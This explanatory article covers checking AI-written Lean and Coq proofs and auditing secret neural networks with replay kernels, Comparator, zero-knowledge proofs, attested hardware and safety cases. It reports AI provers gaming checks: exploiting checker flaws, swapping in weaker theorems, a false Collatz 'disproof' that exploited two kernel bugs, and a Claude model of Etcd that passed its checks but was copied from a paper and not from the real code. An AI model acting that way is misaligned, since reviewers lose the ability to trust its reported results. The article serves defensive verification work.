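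A bug in Lean's `linarith` tactic could make a proof fail, but it couldn't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel would reject the faulty term. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that "you need to trust only the kernel".

ANSSI is more cautious in its rules for Coq, now called Rocq, because data can change on its way to or from the kernel. Plugins, which add new tactics, run inside Coq and can make the kernel accept invalid terms. Coq also loads compiled libraries without checking them again, so someone could alter a file after Coq had checked it.

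Elaboration matters too, because it determines which statement the kernel receives. If the toy theorem declared its inputs as integers (`ℤ`), the file would still compile, but the theorem would cover only eight inputs. ANSSI advises developers to look at the exact type of each new definition, which Coq displays with the command `About`.

### Why AI-written proofs need stricter checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took people about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody will read all 13 million lines, so confidence in the proof has to come from automatic checks.

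The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest proofs and for possibly malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author meant it to be valid. A malicious proof contains code whose only purpose is to get around the system.

An AI-written proof can need the stricter checks even if the people who submit it are honest. A system rewarded whenever a proof passes may learn to exploit a flaw in the check, or to prove an easier statement than the one intended. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that ordinary builds have also accepted invalid proofs for reasons outside the kernel.

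Lean code is still useful evidence. Xena reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code.

### Building the project in isolation

A reviewer should start by rebuilding the project from source in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Lean files can contain programs that run during the build. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, used a sandbox for the Fermat proof because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

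A clean build reveals missing files and code that compiles only on the developer's machine. It can also reveal that someone has checked the parts of a proof but not the whole. For example, Claude's agents worked on a platform that compiled each theorem separately, assuming that any other theorems used in its proof were true. If the platform had allowed two theorems to rely on each other, both could have passed without either being proved.

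When the prove2me platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents advised colleagues to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes that recheck, in which the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. A verification record should likewise state which checks have finished and which are still pending.

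A successful build doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid. The proof's own code runs in the same process as the kernel, so malicious code could interfere with the check.

The build also depends on the version of the proof assistant. ANSSI requires developers to start new projects with the latest release of Coq, to state which version they used, and to supply every third-party library. Evaluators then check Coq's list of critical bugs. If a bug affects that version, they must confirm that the project doesn't use the affected feature. This rule is worth copying for Lean.

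### Listing axioms and finding unfinished proofs

The Lean command `#print axioms toy_safe` lists the axioms that the toy theorem depends on. The output should be `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the three standard axioms that Mathlib relies on. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because an author can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem itself.

Lean's `#print axioms` command also finds unfinished proofs. Authors write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean then compiles the file with a warning. If a theorem depends on such a gap, even through a lemma in another file, `sorryAx` appears in its list of axioms.

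Searching the text for `sorry` is a useful extra check because it finds gaps in lemmas that the main theorem doesn't use. But it can't replace the axiom list, because it misses gaps in libraries the reviewer didn't search and flags harmless uses, such as a theorem stated for comparison without a proof.

In Coq, the tactic `admit` and the command `Admitted` skip proofs in a similar way, and ANSSI bans both from finished work. It also bans options that weaken the kernel. Since version 8.11, for example, developers have been able to switch off some of the kernel's checks for individual definitions. Coq reports those definitions as axioms, so an evaluator can find them.

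An axiom list can be wrong or incomplete. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's discussion forum, points out that `#print axioms` is part of the user interface and may have its own bugs. A false proof that exploits a kernel bug may also need no extra axioms.

The list of axioms can also change while the theorem stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a recheck of the 26 Lean files behind a website's claims. A one-line theorem about even numbers used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, because the proof of a basic fact in Lean's library had changed. The added axiom, `Classical.choice`, is harmless, but a reviewer comparing the new output with an old record would see a mismatch. The record should therefore give the Lean version next to the list.

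### Replaying the proof in a separate checker

A replay rechecks the compiled or exported proof in a new process, without running the tactics or plugins that produced it. This catches invalid terms that a plugin added without a kernel check, and compiled files that someone altered later. It doesn't show that the theorem is the one the reader cares about.

Coq comes with a replay tool called coqchk. ANSSI requires evaluators to run it on the project and all the libraries the project uses, and to confirm from the output that coqchk checked the main theorems. If coqchk finds an inconsistency, that part of the evaluation fails. If coqchk never finishes, the evaluators have to report that, and the developers may not use plugins from outside the standard library.

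If the replay tool uses the same kernel code, it will repeat that code's bugs. Lean therefore has several independent kernels, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check`, which exports a project and replays it in a sandbox with the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda and three other kernels. The command has been available since Lean 4.35.0, so reviewers no longer need to set up each kernel themselves.

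### Comparing the proved statement with a trusted one

An AI system that can't prove a theorem might prove a weaker one under the same name. Changing -2 to -3 in the toy theorem would be easy to miss in a project with thousands of files, and every test so far would still pass.

A program called Comparator catches such changes. A person writes a short reference file with the statement and `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. It then replays the proof with Lean's kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the statement matches the one in the reference file, as the Lean Language Reference explains. It also rejects any axiom the reviewer hasn't allowed.

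The reviewer then needs to read only the reference file. One package on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, disproves a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its instructions tell auditors to read only the file that defines the number of such pairs and states the theorem.

Comparator can't check whether the reference file expresses the intended claim, so a person has to review that file. It saves less work when a statement depends on many new definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups. Its page on Reservoir lists other assumptions, including that no bug lets code escape the sandbox and that the kernel is correct. If the reviewer also switches on nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

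### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, even though it was wrong.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. The Lean developers had a fix an hour after his report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

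The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type describes data built up step by step, such as a tree. It is nested if the description uses another type, as when each tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to deal with the nesting. If part of the original description didn't affect the data, it vanished from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An invalid part could therefore go unnoticed, which made it possible to prove `False`.

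The Collatz file also passed an older copy of nanoda, which didn't have this bug but had an unrelated one. The file exploited both bugs at once. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

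The postmortem identifies no genuine theorem that depended on the bug. An ordinary proof is very unlikely to have used it by accident, because Lean catches the invalid term during elaboration. Only code that sends declarations directly to the kernel can exploit it. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could get past Comparator. Anyone relying on an older AI-written proof should recheck it with current kernels.

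The developers added tests for the exploit and made the public Comparator service run an up-to-date nanoda by default. OpenAI also used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes, and it found several. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe other faults that the developers fixed that summer. The table shows which check would stop a false proof that used each one:

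| Fault | Fixed in | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepted definitions with undeclared variables | 4.32.1 | Comparator, even with only the official kernel |
| The kernel skipped a check in nested types | 4.32.2 | A current version of nanoda |
| Earlier comparisons affected later ones | 4.33.1 | nanoda |
| The kernel misjudged whether something was a proposition | 4.33.1 | Probably lean4lean, but nanoda accepted the false proof |
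| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | 4.33.1 | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| An arithmetic library gave wrong results in rare cases | 4.33.1 | Any kernel that doesn't use that library |

Even a record that a proof was "accepted by two kernels" is therefore incomplete without the version of each kernel. The last two faults were in software the kernel depends on, so reading the kernel's code would not have revealed them.

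Paulson (2026), one of Isabelle's creators, doubts that second kernels are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He regards storing proof terms as a burden, carried for the sake of a backup that may also fail. Isabelle follows an older design in which only a protected part of the program can create theorems, so the system doesn't have to keep a proof term for each one.

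Paulson wrote this on 30 July. In the following weeks, nanoda rejected several false proofs that the official kernel had accepted. Those proofs came from people who were looking for bugs, so they don't show that a second kernel has ever caught an honest mathematician's mistake. But a second kernel is worth running on AI-written proofs, because the main worry there is deliberate attacks and accidental loopholes.

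### What it cost to recheck Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic asked Buzzard to review the Fermat proof before announcing it. His own machine soon ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that the build succeeded and that the proof passed Comparator. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

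A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, according to Claude's own assessment of the project. An 8-core laptop would need about three days even if build time scaled perfectly with the number of cores, and few laptops have anywhere near enough memory.

There is little reason to doubt Buzzard's result, but the trusted base for his check includes a machine the developer supplied. In a dispute over a safety-critical product, a reviewer should rent a similar machine from someone else.

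Anthropic also ran the checker nanoda, which accepted every declaration. The team had modified nanoda to run faster. It published the changes and says they don't alter the logical rules. A record should include such modifications, because the checker that ran differs from the public version.

Long proofs also take a lot of work to maintain. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of its proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repair. A team that puts off upgrading keeps the old kernel's bugs, but it can still export its proofs and check them with a newer kernel if that kernel can read the old export format.

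Replaying a proof usually takes much less computation than building it, because the kernel doesn't repeat the search. Going by the figures for the Fermat proof, Mathlib takes around 18 minutes to build on 96 cores. One of the new kernels can check an exported copy of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. A developer could publish an exported proof so that reviewers don't have to build the project or run its code, though they would still have to compare the statement proved with the one claimed.

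External kernels can't yet handle the largest projects, according to De Moura, who mentions one with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. The Lean developers are working on compact export formats and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, the largest proofs, which are also the hardest for people to read, will be the hardest to check independently.

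### Software written by and for AI agents

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude described the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but warn that it doesn't show that the toolkit is correct.

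A programmer can easily confirm each bug by looking at the code or reproducing the failure. A proof is harder to use as evidence because it is about the AI's Lean model of the program, which may differ from the program itself, as with converted Rust code.

Suppose the online shop with the AI refund system asked an AI to formalise its payment code. The real program retries a refund when it gets no reply from the payment company, so it can refund a customer twice. If the AI left the retry out of its model, it could prove that, in the model, no order's refunds exceed its price. The proof would pass every kernel and use only the standard axioms, but the shop could still lose money by refunding customers twice.

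Tolmach and Klaus describe a mistake like this in a test where Claude had to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude's model of it passed every check, but was essentially copied from the appendix of a paper about the general method Etcd uses and had little to do with Etcd's own code. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

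A translator with fixed rules is a better way to link the program and the model. Fixing a mistake in one of its rules corrects every translation that uses that rule. It takes less work to run the program and the model on many generated inputs and compare the results. In the refund example, this could reveal the second payment if the tests include a missing reply, but it doesn't prove that the program and the model agree.

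Lean's new kernel con-leche is a much stronger example of AI-written verified software. Claude wrote the program and its proof in Lean under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof is about the program itself, so nobody had to write a separate model. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold in some mathematical structure. Therefore, con-leche could not accept a proof of `False` if the program runs as written.

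A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche behave differently from its source code. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

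Con-leche's proof still assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. A reviewer can reduce this risk by also checking the proof with nanoda.

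## Review when the model or the proof is secret

A certificate for a neural network concerns equations that contain the network's weights, so publishing the certificate usually means publishing the weights too. Companies that sell access to a model rarely want to publish the weights, and some organisations may not be allowed to. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to predict patients' risks. The weights could leak information about the patients, so releasing them might break US health-privacy law.

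### What the toy network's certificate gives away

Three of the five equations in the toy network's certificate contain all of its weights:

```
e1:  1*i1 - 1*i2 - b1 = 0
e2:  2*i2 + 1*i3 - b2 = 0
e3:  1*f2 - 1*f1 - o  = 0
```

The other two equations describe how a ReLU works and reveal nothing about the weights.

Deleting the equations and publishing only the multipliers would still reveal some of the network's weights. The certificate that Isac and colleagues published includes a lemma that v2 is always active. Its proof multiplies the lower limit on i2 by 2 and the lower limit on i3 by 1, which are v2's weights. In the case where v1 is active, the certificate multiplies the lower limit on i2 by 3. Since 2 of that comes from v2, the remaining 1 is the size of v1's weight on i2. A large certificate contains many thousands of such sums, so an outsider could probably work out much of the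 network from them.

Counterexamples are less of a problem, because anyone who can use the model can try one without seeing the weights.

### What each kind of review asks people to trust

| Route | What happens | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site access | A reviewer checks the files at the developer's office and signs a confidentiality agreement | The reviewer |
| Published hash alone | The developer fixes one model without showing it | The developer's word that the model has the property |
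| Attested hardware | A protected part of a computer runs the checker and signs the result | The hardware maker |
| Two-party computation | The developer and the reviewer calculate the result together, without showing each other their data | The developer, who could enter false weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves that a valid certificate exists | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |

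On-site access is the oldest of these methods. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues point out in *ZKSMT* that companies selling cryptographic software for US government systems already have to let auditors inspect it. A reviewer of a neural network could bring a checker, build the equations from the network file, check the certificates and leave with only the results. The reviewer could also look at things that nobody thought to prove, which none of the cryptographic methods allow. But outsiders have to trust the reviewer, whom the developer may be paying, and a second opinion requires another visit.

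The developer should publish a hash of the model before the visit, so that the reviewer can confirm which file the results are about. For a small network, a plain hash can reveal the weights. The toy network has eight weights, counting two that are 0. An outsider who knew that they were all whole numbers from -2 to 2 would have only 390,625 possibilities to check, and a laptop could hash all of them in about a second. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

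Cryptographers call the result a commitment. They describe it as "hiding" because nobody can work out the contents from it, and "binding" because the developer can't later claim that it contained a different model.

### Running the checker inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a secret model:

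1. The environment starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that this image created this key.
2. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model, encrypted with the key. The auditor sends the test code and data in the same way.
3. The environment runs the tests and outputs a single result.
4. The chip signs another attestation, which links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. It goes into a public log.

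When a customer later uses the model, a new environment compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's servers with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost almost 50 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU, and they expect GPUs that support such environments to reduce the overhead to about five times.

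The test code ran benchmarks, but it could instead be a proof checker. This might be easier, because a checker such as Carcara runs on a CPU. The program that turns the network into equations would also have to run in the environment, because otherwise a developer could supply a valid certificate for a different network. Large certificates could need more memory than the environment has.

Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have broken several such environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from different makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. Each repetition makes the result more trustworthy, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the environments is enough to expose the model.

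### Calculating the result together

Sometimes the reviewer also has data to keep secret, such as a patient's. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer and a data owner to jointly compute bounds on a network's output. Each side splits its numbers into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and gives one part to the other side. They then calculate on the parts, and only the data owner learns the final bound. The computation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection.

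The method assumes that both sides follow the rules, and that a third party who supplies random numbers doesn't collude with either. It doesn't produce a proof that anyone else can check. The method may be enough for two hospitals that trust each other but can't share data. It is a poor fit for an audit, where the main worry is that the developer will cheat.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

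With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. For the toy network's certificate, the steps would be:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree on what is public: the property, the number of neurons and the checker's rules.
2. The developer publishes commitments to the eight weights and to the multipliers.
3. They write the checker as a list of equations and inequalities about the secret numbers. One of them states that the coefficient of i2 in the final sum is the multiplier of e1 times v1's weight on i2, plus the multiplier of e2 times v2's weight on i2. Here that is 1 × (-1) + (-1) × 2 = -3. Another states that the largest possible value of the sum is negative.
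4. The developer's software produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy the whole list.
5. Anyone can run a program that accepts or rejects this proof, using only the commitments and the public information.

Many systems use polynomials to check equations between secret numbers, because two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) applies this to logical statements joined by "or". If each simple statement has a number, "statement 2 or statement 5" becomes (X - 2)(X - 5). The weaker claim "2 or 5 or 9" follows from it, and its polynomial is the same one multiplied by (X - 9).

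To prove this step, the developer commits to all three polynomials, and the reviewer then picks a random value for X. If X is 10, the short polynomial gives 40 and the extra factor gives 1, so their product matches the long polynomial's value of 40. If the developer had committed to (X - 8) as the extra factor, the product would be 80 and the reviewer would notice the mismatch. In practice X comes from an enormous range, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing, and the developer masks the values so that they don't reveal the polynomials.

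### Results for logic and for Lean

Luo and colleagues ran a proof checker on a secret proof and proved in zero knowledge that the checker accepted it. The secret proofs showed that Boolean formulas are unsatisfiable, which is how many tools establish that a program can't reach an error. Safety proofs for four Linux and Windows drivers took under five minutes each. Larger proofs about floating-point programs took between three minutes and just over three hours, and one with 600,000 steps ran out of memory.

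The formulas in these tests were public. The method can also hide a formula, but then it doesn't show that the formula describes the developer's secret program. Luo and colleagues leave that problem to later work. A neural-network certificate has the same weakness if nobody proves that its equations came from the committed weights.

ZKSMT extends the method to arithmetic, including a rule based on Farkas' lemma. It handled a proof with 200,000 steps in about three hours. Its arithmetic covers only whole numbers, so someone would have to extend it before it could check PICID's certificates. Even minimised certificates for ACAS Xu contain tens of thousands of lists of multipliers, so checking one in zero knowledge would probably take many hours.

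Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built *zkPi*, a system that proves a Lean theorem has a valid proof without revealing the proof. They tried it on 2,000 theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib, with eight processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per theorem. It succeeded for 57.9% of the standard library theorems and 14.1% of the Mathlib theorems. Each zero-knowledge proof is 240 bytes long, however long the original proof was.

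| Theorem | Setup | Creating the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b" is equivalent to "b and a" | 1 minute | 23 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Pigeonhole principle | 11 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 second |
| A sorting program is correct | 5.5 hours | 49 minutes | 26 seconds |

The setup can be reused for other proofs of the same size or smaller. Whoever runs it has to delete some secret numbers afterwards, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. A reviewer should therefore ask who ran the setup.

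Most failures on Mathlib were due to a lack of memory. Another 20.5% of its theorems use quotient types, which zkPi doesn't support. Mathlib builds the real numbers from quotient types, so zkPi couldn't handle the toy theorem as written.

One of the examples that worked is close to what a software company would want. The theorem is that some function removes duplicates from a list and loses nothing else. The function is part of the secret proof, so customers can learn that the company has a correct program without seeing the program.

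### The newest results for neural networks

Zhong and colleagues avoid large certificates by proving that a bound calculation was done correctly. Their system, PANDA, uses CROWN, which propagates bounds using linear formulas. The developer runs CROWN as usual, commits to the weights and every intermediate number, and proves that each step followed CROWN's rules.

Checking a step can be much easier than finding it. For example, CROWN uses the line (x + 1)/2 as an upper bound for a ReLU whose input is between -1 and 1. PANDA only has to prove that this line meets the ReLU at both ends, where the values are 0 and 1, because a ReLU is convex, so it stays below the line in between. For smooth functions such as tanh, checking four points is enough.

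The largest network tested has 2.9 million parameters and classifies handwritten digits. With ReLUs, creating a proof took just under four minutes on one processor core, and checking it took about ten seconds. The proof was 17 megabytes. CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds, so secrecy made the calculation take about 500 times as long. That is still practical for a few important properties. An earlier system, FairProof, worked on a network with ten neurons but failed on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 neurons.

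PANDA is limited by CROWN, which is incomplete and could prove only 3 of 100 properties on one benchmark for telling text by people from text by robots. PANDA's published code also leaves out the parts that hide the weights, so it isn't yet suitable for a secret model. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding those parts would make the code slower by a small factor.

The most serious limit is rounding. PANDA stores numbers as integers, and Zhong and colleagues haven't proved that an accepted proof guarantees robustness, even for the rounded network. PANDA agreed with CROWN in every test, but they tested only properties that CROWN had already proved, so the tests couldn't have shown PANDA accepting a false claim. They report that another new system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding, though it is slower and its proofs are larger. Until PANDA does the same, a record should list its results separately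 from proved properties.

### Linking the proof to the model in use

A zero-knowledge proof about a committed model doesn't show that customers get that model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which the provider returns a zero-knowledge proof with every answer. If that proof used the same commitment as the proof about the model, a customer would know that the answer came from the network with the proved property. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge methods like this one as orders of magnitude slower than attested hardware.

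The commitment in a system like PANDA also differs from the SHA-256 hash of the model file, and a reader can't tell whether both refer to the same model. Someone who has seen the weights has to confirm that they do, or the developer has to prove it in zero knowledge.

### What has to stay public

Suppose the toy network's developer proves in zero knowledge that the network "meets its safety specification" but keeps the specification secret. The specification might require only that the output be greater than -1,000, or it might set contradictory limits on the inputs. The proof would be valid in either case, but the public would learn nothing about whether the network is safe.

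Assumptions should also be public. zkPi keeps the list of axioms public and has the reviewer's program check it separately, because a developer who could hide an axiom could assume the theorem instead of proving it. ZKSMT requires both sides to agree on the rules of inference. The developer should also publish the coverage map and the meaning and scaling of the inputs.

Auditors often keep their tests secret because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it better at anything else. A formal property doesn't have this problem if it covers all the inputs that matter, because a network trained to satisfy it does satisfy it.

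Local robustness is an exception, because each proof covers only inputs close to a given one. A developer could train the network to be robust at a few known inputs, or publish only the proofs that succeeded. The reviewer should therefore choose the inputs after the developer has committed to the weights, and the record should give the result for each one, including those without a proof.

A few specifications are too dangerous to publish, such as a list of DNA sequences that a machine must refuse to make. In that case the developer can publish a commitment to the list and let a regulator read it. The record should name the people who read the list, because everyone else has to rely on their judgement.

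## What safety cases, standards and laws require

Developers of cars, medical devices and other high-risk products often use a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step of the argument. A verification record can supply some of that evidence, but a regulator who has read the record still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Standards and laws determine how much of the evidence a developer has to write down.

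### How a proof enters a safety case

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram dating from 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes its six elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a solution is the evidence for a goal. Context nodes specify what the claim is about, assumption nodes state what the argument takes for granted, and justification nodes explain why a step is acceptable.

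Here is a small fragment for the toy network, written as a table instead of a diagram:

| Node | Attached to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | | In use, the output stays above -2 |
| Context C1 | G1 | The network is toy.onnx, with its SHA-256 hash, and runs in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Assumption A1 | G1 | The processor works as its manual describes |
| Strategy S1 | G1 | Prove a stronger claim for exact arithmetic, then deal with rounding and bad inputs |
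| Justification J1 | S1 | An output above -1.5 that shifts by less than 0.5 stays above -2 |
| Goal G2 | S1 | In exact arithmetic, the output is above -1.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1 |
| Solution Sn1 | G2 | UNSAT for "output at most -1.5", with a certificate that passed its check |
| Goal G3 | S1 | Rounding shifts the output by less than 0.5 |
| Solution Sn2 | G3 | A calculated limit on the rounding error |
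| Goal G4 | S1 | The network never runs on an input outside 0 to 1 |
| Solution Sn3 | G4 | Test results for the code that checks inputs |

The verifier's result supports only G2. G4 relies on tests, so the developer can't describe G1 as proved, even though the certificate is valid. If someone retrains the network, its hash no longer matches C1, and a reviewer can see that Sn1 is about a different network.

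The proof assumed the limit on inputs, but here the limit is a goal because an assumption node in GSN has no evidence below it. If a developer can test or monitor something, making it a goal shows reviewers that it needs evidence. A1 stays an assumption because this developer has no practical way to check the processor.

Some assumptions are much larger than A1. Yan and colleagues reproduce a standard example whose top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument deals with each hazard in turn and assumes that the developers have identified all of them. If they missed one, the system could be dangerous even if every proof in the safety case were valid.

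### Generating evidence from verification runs

Engineers usually add verification results to a safety case by hand, so the evidence can go out of date when the system changes. Yan and colleagues automate most of this for robot software. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, using a template, and a program translates it into a formal assertion. Verification tools check the assertion against a model of the software, and another program adds the result to the safety case. The verification tools are Isabelle and two model checkers, FDR and PRISM, which explore the states a model can reach.

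They tried this on a mail-delivery robot, a high-voltage controller for a painting robot, the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. The automated translation and updating took less than 0.7 seconds in the largest case, not counting verification. Writing a requirement with the template took an engineer 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 3 to 10 minutes to write a formal assertion by hand and another minute or two to update the safety case. By these figures, an expert saves little time the first time. The benefit comes when the model changes, because the tools can then repeat everything without help.

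The models were small, with only a few assertions each, and the results are about those models rather than the code on the robots.

Someone still has to read the assertions, because an automatic entry that reads "passed" can hide problems in them. For example, the high-voltage controller must change the voltage set point to 0 when the power supply is switched off. The generated assertion allows no other event between the switch-off and the new set point. But FDR checks only whether the model can produce a forbidden sequence of events. A controller that froze at the switch-off would produce none, so it would pass without ever setting the voltage to 0. A separate check for deadlock could catch this. The printed assertion also seems to contain a copying mistake, because after the first switch-off it continues with the requirement for a different output.

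In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) generate evidence about code that has flown. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write runtime monitors, which watch a system while it runs and call an alarm function when it breaks a rule. Copilot's compiler turns each monitor into a C program, and a tool called CopilotVerifier proves that the C program and the original monitor raise the same alarms when they receive the same inputs. For each step of the proof, the tool can print the exact formula and a description in English. Scott and colleagues use these formulas and descriptions to sketch a GSN argument for a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of recent temperatures drops below 18 degrees.

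CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot, including one where the C code gave the sign of 0 as 1. It also verified a monitor that warns when a drone gets too close to another aircraft. The main proof step took less than a second, partly because the tool only checks that both programs apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, without analysing the arithmetic itself.

The developers of monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center supplied the proof along with randomised tests of memory use, running time and crashes. Good safety cases will probably contain this kind of mixture for some time. Each assumption needs its own node in the safety case. For example, CopilotVerifier analyses code compiled without optimisation. If the drone runs an optimised version, the safety case has to assume that the compiler optimised it correctly. Scott and colleagues haven't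 yet shown that auditors accept this kind of evidence, and they plan to work with auditors to improve its format.

Safety cases also need a way to show that evidence is missing. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose labels for goals whose evidence will come later, and for goals that someone has to reopen because a monitor detected a problem. In the toy example, G4 would reopen if the log showed that the network had run on an input of 1.4. The paper's software rebuilds parts of a GSN argument whenever PRISM results change, though people still have to link FDR results by hand. The researchers tried it on an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store, but not yet on a real project.

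### Records that software can read

A GSN diagram is for people. Two recent proposals describe records that a program could check before each release.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "Formal Safety Assertion" with six fields: an identifier for the property, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a hash of the model and a link to the logs. In the paper's example, an image classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 under an automated attack, and the context gives the network's architecture, dataset and PyTorch version.

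This is a test result, despite the word "formal" in the name, and a stronger attack might produce a lower score. The format has no separate field for assumptions or for whether the evidence is a proof or a test. A developer could put both in the context field, but a program that compares records wouldn't look for them there.

Zhao also gives rules for combining records when developers combine components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, one suggested rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but the pair's actual score can be lower. Suppose that, out of 100 attacked images, the first model is wrong on 20 and the second is wrong on a different 40. They disagree on those 60 images, and if the tie-break picks the wrong answer every time, the pair is right on only 40. A rule like this needs its own proof before anyone uses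 it to approve a release.

Zhao built a prototype and tried it on a language model that looks up documents before answering. The prototype automatically blocked versions that broke a safety policy. This is a reasonable first test of the software, but it doesn't test whether the combined scores are right.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes a record for each piece of work in an engineering project that uses AI. The record includes the requirement in ordinary language, the approved formal version, the method of checking, the evidence, the kind of guarantee, and what happens if the evidence isn't good enough. Tan separates the question of whether the checker is sound from whether the formal version matches the requirement, and points out that approving a formal version doesn't prove that it matches.

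Tan tested the idea on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, split into 17 tasks. An AI system wrote a program that produced the 3D design, which passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses were also favourable. But Tan had decided in advance to require evidence that a finer calculation would give similar results. The evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for a decision instead of counting as passed.

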